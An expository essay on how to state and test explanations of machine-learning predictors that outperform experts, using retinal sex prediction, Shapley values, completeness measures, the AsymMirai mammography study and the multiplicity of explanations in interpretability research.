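# Testing explanations of superhuman predictors: falsifiable claims and post hoc stories

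## Predictors that outdo experts, and what explaining them means

A superhuman predictor is a computer model that predicts a recorded outcome better than the relevant experts can from the same input. The input may be a heart tracing, a scan or a case file, and the outcome a death, a diagnosis or a new arrest. Researchers build such models with machine learning. They give a program many past cases and their outcomes, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, often millions of them, until its predictions fit those outcomes. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and it usually can't be worked out by reading the numbers. So when such a model outperforms the experts, people want to know what it has learned.

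An explanation states in human terms which features of the input the predictor responds to and, often, why those features predict the outcome. Explanations are easy to produce, but it is much harder to tell whether one is a scientific claim or a post hoc story. A post hoc story is an explanation that someone fitted after seeing the results and that no available result would have counted against.

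### Training on outcomes

Many medical image models learn to reproduce the grades that doctors have given to several thousand images. Such a model can outperform a single doctor because it averages out the errors of many and does not get tired. But if no doctor reads a particular sign from the images, the grades don't reflect it, so training does not reward the model for finding it. *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* makes this criticism of models that learn from what experts have defined in advance.

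Outcome training uses labels that come from a recorded outcome rather than from someone's reading of the image. Sau, Pastika and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram for mortality and cardiovascular risk estimation*, trained a model on 1.16 million heart tracings from 189,539 patients to predict how long each patient would live. The labels came from the patients' survival, regardless of how a cardiologist would have read the tracings. In this kind of training, any property of the input that correlates with early death helps the model reduce its error, even if no one has a name for that property. This can allow a model to outperform experts, but it can also lead the model to depend on something useless, such as the make of machine used in the ward for the sickest patients, because the training procedure rewards useful and useless properties alike.

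Training on outcomes makes superhuman performance possible but does not guarantee it. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained a model to predict from a photograph of the eye whether a person would have a heart attack or similar event within five years. The model did about as well as a standard risk calculator. A different result from the same study has become a favourite puzzle in the field.

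### Telling a person's sex from the retina

The retina is the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A photograph of it shows a pale spot where the optic nerve leaves (the optic disc), the blood vessels that branch out from there, and a darker central area, the macula, whose centre is the fovea. Eye doctors study such photographs for signs of disease, but had never thought they revealed the patient's sex. Poplin and colleagues trained a network on photographs from 284,335 patients, and it could predict the patient's sex. Sex is not a later event like death, but the label comes from a register and does not depend on anyone's reading of the photograph, which is the property that matters.

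The usual measure of such a model is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one man and one woman at random from the test patients. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the man's photograph the higher "male" score:

AUC = P(score of a random man > score of a random woman)

with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Poplin and colleagues reported 0.97 in each of two cohorts, a cohort being a group of people whose data come from one place, period or programme. One consisted of British research volunteers, the other of mostly diabetic patients at American screening clinics. Both sources had also supplied training photographs, though from other patients, so this was a milder test than a wholly new clinic would have been.

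A model with an AUC of 0.97 may get more or fewer than 97% of its answers right, because accuracy also depends on where the line between "male" and "female" is drawn. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot, Pontikos and colleagues, 2021) describes a second model for the task, which had an AUC of 0.93 and classified 86.5% of photographs correctly. For one test photograph, the recorded sex differed from the genetic sex, and the model's answer matched the genetic sex. One photograph proves little, but it is a reminder that recorded labels can be wrong.

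Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, gave 26 ophthalmologists the task that the AUC describes. Each doctor saw 100 pairs of photographs, one male and one female, and picked the male. They got 51.6% right, which is no better than chance, and 31 people who knew nothing about eyes did just as well. The doctors saw different photographs from those used to test Poplin's model, and Delavari's own network, trained on only a few thousand images, reached 0.66 and 0.73 on its two test sets. Still, the gap between the doctors' 0.52 and the 0.97 of Poplin's model is too large for the difference in photographs to explain much of it.

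The ability to predict sex from retinal images is now common. All the general-purpose retinal models compared in *Evaluation of Clinically Steerable Retinal Image Generation from Foundation Model Latent Spaces* (2026) do it well, but *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) still describes the features responsible as elusive. A feature here is a property of the input that people can name and score, such as the brightness of the ring around the optic disc.

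### Why an expert cannot vouch for the explanation

Doctors can check explanations of most medical models against knowledge that predates the models. If a model detects diabetic eye disease and the explanation points to small haemorrhages, an ophthalmologist knows what a haemorrhage looks like and that it is a sign of the disease.

Experts have no such knowledge about how sex shows in the retina. An ophthalmologist who hears that men have more prominent vessels would find that plausible, since men and women differ in body size and blood pressure. If the explanation had been that women have more prominent vessels, hormones would have made it sound just as plausible. Korot and colleagues note that researchers have proposed sex hormones as an influence on blood flow in the eye but have not reached a consensus. Because the ophthalmologist could have approved either explanation, their approval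 doesn't test the one given.

Poplin's study shows the difference in one set of results. For age, smoking and blood pressure, the explanation method highlighted the blood vessels, which Poplin and colleagues called encouraging, presumably because doctors already connect those traits with vessels. For sex, it highlighted mainly the optic disc, a result that no doctor had grounds to find either encouraging or worrying.

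### How people arrive at explanations

Heat maps, also called saliency or attention maps, are the most common tool. A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to the model's score, but it does not show what about those parts mattered. Delavari and colleagues point out, for example, that a bright patch over the optic disc does not show which property of the disc mattered. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, prints two nearly identical heat maps for one picture of a dog, the first for the answer "Siberian husky" and the second for "transverse flute". Poplin's heat maps also came from separate, smaller networks, so they are only indirect evidence about the network that scored 0.97.

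An edited example, also called a counterfactual, is a real image changed until the model's answer flips. A generative model, a program that produces lifelike images, keeps the changes small and realistic. People then compare the two versions and name the difference. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* describes the method for retinal disease. Delavari and colleagues used a cruder, related method without a generative model. When they changed photographs to move the model's answer towards "male", thick vessel-like tubes appeared and the optic disc grew sharper.

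Researchers can fit a simpler stand-in model, such as a short list of rules, to a predictor's scores. People can read the stand-in, but it can match the scores closely while relying on different features. Rudin's example is a tool that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. Both correlate with race in the data, so a stand-in could reproduce the tool's scores with the rule "because they are black", even though the tool does not use race. A model fitted to the outcome itself can also be mistaken for an explanation of a network. Korot and colleagues cite a regression that predicts patients' sex from named retinal features with an AUC of 0.78. Its makers fitted it to the patients' sex, not to a network's scores, so it describes male and female eyes and is not direct evidence of what any network uses. They also had only 111 photographs to fit it to, so it is hard to tell why it performed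 worse than the big networks.

The remaining approach is to read features from the model's internals. A network passes an image through layers of simple units, and researchers look for units, or combinations of units, that become active for one recognisable thing. A newer tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity as a sum of a few components from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each component matches something people can name, but the naming is still a human judgment. Delavari and colleagues make the same complaint about pictures of what a unit or layer responds to most, because what people take from them depends on subjective impressions.

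### A claim that forbids something

All these methods produce candidate explanations. A candidate is worth testing if it is falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something we could observe. The philosopher Karl Popper made falsifiability the mark of a scientific claim.

*The network gives a higher male score when the ring around the optic disc is darker, and it can do so because that ring is darker in men.*

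*The network integrates subtle sex-related patterns across the retina.*

The first explanation rules out at least two results. One is that men's rings turn out to be as light as women's in a large new group of patients. The other is that the male score stays the same when someone lightens the ring in a photograph and changes nothing else. Either result would count against the explanation, and Delavari and colleagues later measured the ring in photographs that had not been used to come up with it.

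No finding could contradict the second explanation. If researchers find a difference between male and female retinas, it can be counted as one of the patterns, and if they find none, the patterns can be called too subtle to detect.

Published explanations often fall between falsifiable claims and post hoc stories. Korot and colleagues ran their model on 714 photographs that specialists had rejected as too poor to read, and it still got 77.0% right. They suggest that it responds to "subtle pixel-level luminance variations" that people probably cannot distinguish. This may be true, but it is hard to say which photograph would contradict it. Specifying how large the variations are and what kind of blurring should remove them would begin to make the explanation falsifiable.

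### Two senses of "post hoc"

Researchers in this field call an explanation post hoc when it is made after training, for a model that did not come with one. Every method described above is post hoc in that sense, which is harmless, because scientific hypotheses usually come after an observation that prompted them. Delavari and colleagues openly used heat maps and altered images only as inspiration, then wrote down 14 specific guesses and tested them on new data.

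In the harmful sense, a "post hoc story" is an explanation that is safe from refutation. Suppose someone says that the model responds to a darker ring around the disc. A new clinic finds no difference in darkness, so they change the explanation to "contrast at the edge of the disc". When the edge also turns out to be the same in both sexes, they change it to "the overall appearance of the disc region". Each version fits everything known so far because its author adjusted it to fit. The date of an explanation does not show whether it is post hoc in this sense. That depends on what its author would have accepted as a refutation before the next result came in.

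### Whether a predictor needs explaining at all

Some writers on medical AI hold that a model with a good enough test record needs no explanation. Their best argument is the history of medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century without knowing how it worked, while convincing explanations led to harm. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (2025), a review of the debate, collects examples. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make cancer less likely to return, until trials showed that it didn't. Doctors expected drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats to protect heart-attack patients, but the drugs raised mortality. If plausible mechanisms fail this often, it is better to test whether a model's scores are accurate for a given decision and a given kind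 of patient, and to use it only for those. I find no good answer to this as an argument about when to use a model.

 It does not extend to knowledge: an accurate score tells nobody what produces the outcome or how to change it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to give doctors the trust, transparency or protection against bias that people expect from them in decisions about a single patient. The methods themselves can fail, and a doctor looking at one heat map for one patient can hardly tell when they do. Babic and colleagues, quoted in Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, call the result "ersatz understanding", the false impression of understanding the model better. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*,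 Ghassemi still considers explanations useful for auditing systems for flaws and biases. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) have since responded to the critics in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*.

Rudin would avoid the problem by using interpretable models, whose workings people can follow directly. She argues that if an explanation agreed with the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. A separate explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and its user does not know where. She also denies that interpretability usually reduces accuracy. COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict rearrest, takes more than 130 factors, yet a three-rule model based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest equally well.

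That evidence comes mostly from tables of meaningful quantities, whereas a photograph is a grid of pixels. Rudin thinks that some interpretability is possible for images too. Delavari and colleagues describe a small test of this, an earlier study that predicted sex from retinal images with a network interpretable by design, which adds up evidence from small patches of the image. The optic disc gave most of the evidence for "male" and the macula most of the evidence for "female", but the network's makers could not say what about these regions indicated sex.

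For scientists, the explanation may be the whole point. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, argue that explanation combined with causal reasoning lets people learn from models that outperform them. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, shows how people can learn from a model even when it stays opaque. He relies on an old philosophical distinction between the context of discovery, where ideas come from, and the context of justification, where people establish whether they are true.

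In one of his cases, mathematicians suspected a link between the geometric and the algebraic quantities that describe a knot. A network that predicted an algebraic quantity, the signature, from the geometric ones was right about 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. An analysis of its inputs suggested that three mattered most. The mathematicians conjectured a formula, found counterexamples, revised the formula and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't use the network, so its validity doesn't depend on understanding how the network works.

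A claim about men's retinas can't be proved like a theorem, so its justification has to come from new photographs and experiments. Duede's argument also doesn't cover claims about how a network works. In his other case, a network forecast the locations of earthquake aftershocks far better than existing theory did (an AUC of 0.85 against 0.583), and its forecasts led geophysicists to three stress quantities that they had overlooked. Duede says that it does not matter whether the network represents those quantities, because the new theory is what needs justifying. That is right for a claim about earthquakes, but if someone claims that the network uses those quantities, its opacity is an obstacle again.

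## Stating an explanation so that evidence can contradict it

The explanation "the network recognises men by their wider retinal vessels, which come with a larger body" combines three claims. The claim about the model is that the network's male score depends on vessel width. The claim about the data is that men's vessels are wider. The claim about the world is that body size makes them wider. Each can be false while the others are true, so anyone testing the explanation has to separate them.

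### What evidence each claim needs

The claim about the model has to be tested on the model, by widening the vessels in a photograph, leaving everything else unchanged and checking whether the score rises. The claim about the data can be tested without the model, by measuring the vessels in new photographs and comparing the sexes. Testing the claim about the world requires an experiment, or at least a comparison that holds other causes fixed. If body size is the whole reason for the difference in vessel width, men and women of the same size should have equally wide vessels.

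A claim about the model can be true where the claim about the data is false. For example, a network may learn to predict deaths partly from the make of machine used for the sickest patients. At a hospital that uses that make for everyone, the network still responds to it, even though the make doesn't help predict who dies there.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, describe the opposite case. They used survey data from 25,535 Americans to train a simple model that predicts death within five years based on age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One explanation method attributed part of the predictions to body mass index (BMI), which was not one of the model's inputs. BMI is correlated with waist size, so it may well help predict death in these data, but the model could not have used it.

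A claim can also be true of the data without being true of the world. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of grades from Portuguese schools, on a scale from 0 to 20. Pupils with one more point in Portuguese have on average 0.77 more points in mathematics. But tutoring in Portuguese might not raise mathematics grades, because something else, such as help from parents, could raise both.

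### True to the model or true to the data

BMI got its credit because of a choice inside a popular method, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory. The method reveals a person's features one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the expected score changes when each feature appears:

credit of a feature = average over all orders of (expected score with the feature revealed − expected score just before)

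To compute an expected score when only some features are known, the method has to fill in the others. The observational version fills them in from people who share the known features. Learning someone's BMI then changes their likely waist size, which changes the expected score, so BMI gets credit even if the model does not use it. The interventional version ignores the known features when filling in the rest, so a feature the model does not use gets exactly zero credit.

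Some critics object that the observational version gives credit to features the model doesn't use. Others object that the interventional version runs the model on impossible people, such as someone with a huge waist and a tiny BMI. Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the purpose, and they tested this on two tasks. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers would default, then set each applicant's most important features to the average, one after another. The interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk much faster, so it would be more useful to a rejected applicant who wants to know what to change.

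For the other task they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. The observational ranking found more of the 40. The model had picked a few genes from each correlated group, while the observational version spread credit across the group, so it included causes the model had left out. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives a theoretical reason to use the observational version for learning about data. It shows that, for a model that predicts as well as possible, the values converge on a description of how the information in the data relates to the outcome.

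Chen and colleagues' answer works when people want to know only what the model found, or only whether a feature is a real sign of the outcome. People who explain a superhuman predictor usually want to know both. One ranking of features can't establish both, so the two claims need separate tests.

### Starting from the question

Freiesleben and colleagues similarly distinguish auditing a model from using it for scientific inference. An auditor is sceptical and checks the model against known facts or norms, while a scientist trusts the model enough to learn about the world from it. That trust is reasonable only after several rounds of auditing. Few known facts are available for checking an explanation of a superhuman predictor.

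In a traditional scientific model, each part represents something. In the school example, 0.77 is the strength of an association. A single weight in a neural network has no such meaning, and one unit of a well-studied image network responds to cat heads, car bodies and bees. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore treat only the whole network as a representation of the world, and study it through its inputs and outputs.

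Their procedure has five steps, which they illustrate with a researcher called Laura. She has trained a network on all the pupils' recorded attributes, and its squared error is 8.9, compared with 16.0 for the one-variable model. First, she states her question mathematically, as the expected mathematics grade of pupils with a given Portuguese grade. Second, she checks that a perfect predictor could answer it. It could if she knew how the other attributes vary among pupils with that Portuguese grade, because she could then average the predictions over them. Third, she adopts that average as her explanation method. Fourth, she estimates it from the pupils in her data, and fifth, she works out how uncertain the estimate is.

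Laura can be confident in her estimates for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Outside that range there are few pupils, and the true value may be far from her estimate. Most of the uncertainty comes from the network, since training it on another sample would have produced a different curve. Her error bars also assume that the training procedure finds the right answer on average, which nobody can test. Even so, *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) singles out this treatment of uncertainty as something that interpretability methods often lack.

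The procedure yields associations, so it cannot by itself support a claim about the world. It is also hard to apply to images, because someone has to translate between the vessels and optic discs that scientists ask about and the pixels that the network receives.

### Rewriting a vague explanation

"The model attends to the vessels" is hard to contradict with evidence. Vessels cross most of a retinal photograph, so almost any heat map will show some colour on them, and nobody has specified what the model would do if it did not attend to them. Naming a feature would be a first improvement.

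*The male score depends on the width of the vessels.*

This excludes the vessels' colour, length and branching. But two researchers could measure different vessels in different places until one found support, so the sentence also needs a scoring rule.

*The male score depends on the average width of the six widest vessels, measured half a disc-width from the edge of the optic disc by someone who knows neither the patient's sex nor the score.*

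The sentence still allows wider vessels to either raise or lower the score, so either result would support the explanation. If it included the expected direction, the opposite result would contradict it. It also needs an expected effect size, because with enough photographs even a trivial effect becomes detectable.

*Making those vessels 10% wider raises the male score by at least 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1.*

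If this fails in children or in people with diabetes, its author can reply that it was never about them. Naming the population closes that exit, and naming the refuting result settles in advance what counts as failure. With invented numbers, the full claim could read:

*In photographs of adults aged 40 to 70 without diabetes, from clinics that supplied no training data, making the six widest vessels 10% wider, by the measurement above, raises the male score by at least 0.05 on average. The claim is wrong if the 95% confidence interval for the average rise lies entirely below 0.05.*

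The confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. If it runs from 0.01 to 0.03, the claim is wrong, even though the network responds to vessel width. If it runs from 0.00 to 0.12, the study was too small to show whether the claim is right. Without this rule, the author could present the first result as a success and the second as a near success. The rule helps only if the author writes it down before seeing the test data.

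The claims so far are about the model, so the claim about the data needs its own sentence, such as "In the same population, men's vessels are at least 3% wider than women's by the same measurement."

### Grades of falsifiability

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) grade hypotheses about neural networks from very weak to strong. Their example is about selective units, which respond mainly to one feature, such as curves.

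| Grade | Hypothesis, in short | What it lacks or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Selective units are the foundation of how networks work | "Foundation" is too vague for any result to contradict |
| Weak | If selectivity is important, selective units should exist | Can fail, but units could be selective by chance or without being used |
| Average | If selective units are necessary for the best accuracy, switching them off lowers it | Names a cause, an experiment and a result |
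| Strong | The loss grows with a unit's selectivity, in images that contain its feature; if the network spreads the feature over many units, silencing that combination does more damage | Predicts a pattern and sets a rival against it |

A weak hypothesis can pass when an average one fails, as happened with a network trained to predict text. Researchers found a unit in the network that responded to positive or negative sentiment, so the weak hypothesis passed. But when others switched the unit off, the network could still detect sentiment almost as well.

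The rewritten vessel claim is at least average on this scale. To make it strong, its author would need to add a rival explanation, such as that the network responds to the vessels' contrast rather than their width, and a test whose result would depend on which explanation is right. Leavitt and Morcos also advise researchers to quantify their methods, because people who inspect pictures by eye tend to pick examples that support their explanation.

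In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) say that an interpretation should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. It is reproducible if researchers find the same mechanism when they repeat the analysis and when the inputs change. It is predictive if people can use it to work out how the model will behave in conditions they have not yet tried.

Their example shows why the last property is needed. A program translates "the doctor" into Spanish, which marks the doctor's gender. Suppose that in the training data every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. A unit inside the program switches on whenever the program uses the masculine form. One researcher says the unit detects doctors, which would make the program biased, and another says it detects men, which would not. Both readings fit every training sentence and differ only in their predictions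 for new sentences, such as one about a female doctor.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none has all three properties. Attention maps have none of them. Concept bottleneck models, which predict using concepts labelled by experts, yield falsifiable claims but not predictive ones. These ratings are judgments about methods in general, made in a position paper, not measurements. A researcher can still turn a guess from an attention map into a claim that has all three.

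### How much the explanation accounts for

A precise, well-tested claim may still explain only a small part of what the predictor does. Vessel width could be a real sign of sex and contribute almost nothing to an AUC of 0.97. In *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) measure how much a theory explains by comparing its prediction error with that of a naive baseline and with the lowest error achievable from the same inputs.

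The measure is a ratio because raw accuracy means little on its own. Being right 55% of the time is impressive when predicting the direction of a share price but terrible when predicting the movement of a planet. Cumulative prospect theory, a theory of how people value gambles, had a squared error of 67.38 but captured 95% of what was predictable. The best theory tested of how people imitate random sequences captured 24%.

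They estimated the lowest possible error from data in which the same inputs recur many times. Photographs do not recur, so for an image model the predictor's own error has to stand in:

completeness = (baseline error − explanation's error) / (baseline error − model's error)

The explanation's error is the error of predictions made from the named features alone. Suppose the baseline error is 0.20, the explanation's error is 0.17 and the model's is 0.14. The explanation achieves 0.03 of the model's 0.06 reduction in error, so its completeness is 50%. This figure depends on the baseline and on the cases in the dataset. It also describes only the data, so the features could achieve 50% even if the model made its predictions another way.

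A superhuman predictor is usually interesting for its margin over experts, and an explanation can cover much less of that margin. Suppose the experts' error is 0.16, and it falls to 0.155 when they also get the feature and to 0.14 when they get the model's score instead. The feature accounts for 0.005 / 0.02, or 25%, of the margin. The share is smaller because the experts' judgment already included some of what the feature contributes. If they had been using the feature all along, the share would be zero, and the explanation would describe what the model has in common with the experts.

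### Theories that would have fitted anything

High completeness is less impressive if the explanation could have fitted almost any data. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, measure this with restrictiveness. They make up random patterns of results, fit the theory to each one, and compare its error with the baseline's:

restrictiveness = average over made-up patterns of (theory's error / baseline's error)

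A theory's restrictiveness is 0 if it fits every pattern perfectly and 1 if it never improves on the baseline. The researchers tested prospect theory on 100 made-up patterns of how much people would pay for 25 gambles. The patterns had to make minimal sense, so a better gamble was never worth less than a worse one. The theory's restrictiveness was only 0.29, meaning that it was on average 71% complete on invented behaviour. This makes its 95% completeness on real behaviour look less remarkable.

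Counting adjustable numbers would not have revealed this, since the theory has only three. Without the number that describes how people value money, the theory was still 91% complete, and its restrictiveness rose to 0.49. Fudenberg and colleagues think that number adds too little completeness to justify the restrictiveness it removes. Restrictiveness depends on which made-up patterns people regard as conceivable. Under slightly different ways of drawing those patterns, the full theory's restrictiveness of 0.29 moved between 0.17 and 0.41.

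The same check works for explanations of predictors. Someone who uses thirty retinal measurements with freely chosen weights to explain how a network predicts patients' sex can shuffle the sex labels and see how well the measurements fit the shuffled labels.

*Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) scores theories without fitting them to the test data. It draws their adjustable numbers from values that earlier research considers plausible. Prospect theory keeps 66% of its fitted completeness, and expected utility, an older and simpler theory, keeps 85%. Disappointment aversion keeps 3%, so nearly all its apparent success came from the fitting. Explaining a result by saying "vessel width matters" and leaving the size of the effect to be estimated later has the same weakness, which is another reason to state a size.

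### AsymMirai: a predictor rebuilt on one feature

The Mirai network predicts from screening mammograms whether a woman will develop breast cancer within five years. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* describes a large comparison in which Mirai had an AUC of 0.67, against 0.61 for a standard risk calculator. In *AsymMirai*, Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues (2024) set out to explain Mirai with a single feature, the local difference between the left and right breast.

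The idea came about by accident. Mirai needs images of both breasts, but some public datasets had only one, so the researchers used a mirror image for the other. Mirai then predicted low risk for everyone. The researchers next mirrored complete examinations, and Donnelly and colleagues report that Mirai consistently predicted low risk even when the images contained lesions that called for action. This is direct evidence that Mirai does not predict high risk without a left-right difference.

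To test how well the difference alone could predict cancer, they built AsymMirai. It keeps the type of network that Mirai uses to process each image but replaces the rest with a simple calculation. The program compares the two breasts location by location, takes the largest difference in each of two views and averages those two values. The table gives both models' AUCs on the same patients. Its last column applies the completeness idea to AUC, with guessing (0.5) as the baseline.

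| Cancer within | AsymMirai | Mirai | Share of Mirai's gain over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 | 85% |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 | 82% |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 | 76% |

These shares are high partly because guessing is an easy baseline to beat. The risk calculator in the other comparison had an AUC of 0.61. With that as the baseline, the five-year share would be 50%, though this is only an illustration because the patients differed. The three-year share also varied between groups, from 85% among white patients (AUC 0.73 against 0.77) to 68% among African American patients (0.63 against 0.69).

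Donnelly and colleagues conclude that asymmetry was a key to Mirai's reasoning, and the mirror test supports that conclusion. But the two models' scores correlated at about 0.7, so they share only about half of their variation. AsymMirai gave one woman a moderate risk because an implant was missing from one of the images, while Mirai correctly ranked her low. So Mirai either uses something besides asymmetry or measures asymmetry differently from AsymMirai. The woman's case also separates two of the claims, because AsymMirai responded to a difference between the breasts, as its design requires, but the difference had nothing to do with cancer.

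As an explanation, AsymMirai rules out some predictions. By construction, it cannot give different risks to two women who each have perfectly symmetrical breasts, however dense the tissue. But it computes the difference between the breasts on learned features that nobody has named, so a radiologist can see where the program found an asymmetry but not what kind of asymmetry counts.

The study found an AUC of 0.92 over three years for 183 women in whom AsymMirai highlighted nearly the same spot at successive screenings. The researchers looked at several definitions of "nearly the same" before choosing one, so this result needs testing on new patients with the definition fixed in advance. The test would also have to specify its population. *Validation of the Mirai model for predicting breast cancer risk* reports an AUC of 0.63 for Mirai among 3,110 Mexican women, and 0.55 among the 685 whose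 images came from one make of machine, though with so few women the true value for that group could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 0.69.

These results don't explain why asymmetry precedes cancer. AsymMirai uses the same score for a difference seen a year before diagnosis, which may be the tumour itself, and one seen five years before, which may reflect something that makes a tumour more likely.

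## Why one predictor supports many explanations

A precise claim can pass a test that other explanations would also have passed. A rival explanation is one that fits the evidence so far equally well, and multiplicity means that one predictor has many rival explanations. Different models can predict equally well from different features, several accounts of how a single model works can fit the evidence, and a single visible feature can have several causes.

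### Equally accurate models that use different features

Many different equations can predict the same outcome about equally well. Leo Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses tell different stories about the same crime. His simplest example is an equation that predicts an outcome from five variables out of a possible 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five. Researchers usually report the equation with the smallest error, but many others often come within 1% of it. Breiman sketches three such equations. They contain 14 different variables between them, and only one variable appears twice, so the variables that seem to matter depend on which equation is chosen.

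Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on the same data, changing only its random starting values. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error, each giving a different picture of the data. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, explains that people who fit models to learn how their data arose therefore cannot determine which of the equally good models generated the data.

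In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it allows many equally accurate models and settles on one arbitrarily. Comparing the models' scores may not reveal how they differ. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) distinguishes differences in models' predictions for individual cases from differences in the features behind those predictions, because two models can make the same prediction using different features.

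Models with nearly equal accuracy can differ enough to change a scientific finding. For *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, Bensmail (2025) fitted 10,000 simple models that distinguish tumours from normal tissue by gene activity. The models differed in which patients they were trained on and in how strongly training penalised large weights. Average accuracy was about 98%, and differed by only 0.21 percentage points between strong and weak penalties. Yet the gene HMGCS2 was among the 50 most important in 73 of 100 samples of patients when the penalty was strong, and in none when it was weak. The gene CCK was among them in 2 samples when the penalty was strong and 87 when it was weak. A biologist who fitted only one kind of model would report one of these genes and probably miss the other.

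A claim about the model applies to one trained network. If someone trains the network again and the new version does not use vessel width, the original may still use it. But anyone who says that the outcome is predictable *only* through vessel width has to show that no model can predict it equally well without using vessel width.

### One model that fits several accounts

Suppose that in every available photograph a dark ring around the optic disc comes with wide vessels, and a light ring with narrow ones. A network gives the first kind of photograph a male score of 0.7 and the second kind 0.3. Let A be 1 for a dark ring and 0 for a light one, and let B be 1 for wide vessels and 0 for narrow ones. Then this formula describes the network's scores:

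score = 0.3 + 0.4 × (w × A + (1 − w) × B)

Here w is the ring's share of the effect. With w = 1 the network uses only the ring, with w = 0 it uses only the vessels, and with w = 0.5 it uses both equally. Since A and B are always equal in these photographs, w cancels out, and every value from 0 to 1 fits perfectly.

| Photograph | Uses the ring | Uses the vessels | Uses both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ring, wide vessels | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
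| Light ring, narrow vessels | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dark ring, narrow vessels | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Light ring, wide vessels | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

One photograph of either kind in the bottom two rows, found or made by editing, would help to choose between the accounts, but even a million more of the kinds in the top two rows would not.

### Underspecification and overdetermination

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) applies the term "underspecification" to explanations as well as models. An explanation is underspecified if the observations don't contain enough information to single it out, as with the ring and the vessels. The paper's main remedy is to restrict in advance which explanations are admissible. For example, if the photographs are too coarse to show the width of a vessel, the vessel explanation is ruled out. Allowing only single-feature explanations would rule out "uses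 both" but leave the other two. A restriction is also an assumption, so the paper recommends reporting it as one.

A network's behaviour is overdetermined when several mechanisms are at work in the network and each is sufficient to produce that behaviour. In the paper's example, two units, A and B, each copy an input that is either 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if at least one of the units is 1. Researchers often test an account of a network by keeping the units included in the account, switching off the rest and checking whether the output stays the same. "The output comes from A" passes this test, and so do "from B" and "from both". Preferring the smallest account doesn't decide between A and B, because they are interchangeable.

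The remedy for overdetermination is to test the network further, usually through interventions. If we set A to 1 while the input is 0, the network outputs 1. The account that names only B predicts 0, so it is wrong. Setting B to 1 rules out the account that names only A in the same way, which leaves only "from both". The interventions to try are obvious in a two-unit network, but finding them is an open problem in a large one, where a backup mechanism may operate only for some inputs.

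*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example from a language model, a network trained to predict text. On questions about capital cities, setting 12 chosen units to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing random units had almost no effect. This result fits two explanations. The units could hold the model's knowledge of the capital in question, or they could carry a nearly constant signal that the model needs whatever the country. A second experiment supported the constant signal, because replacing the units' values with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing.

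### Counting the explanations that pass

To find out how many explanations can fit one network, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched exhaustively in networks small enough to allow it. They examined the standards of mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies what algorithm a network runs and where in the network it runs. The field's central notion is the circuit, a part of the network that reproduces a behaviour on its own.

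Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units that computes "exclusive or", which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that not both are. Another is to check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first", and accept either. An explanation must identify which steps the network takes and which units carry them out.

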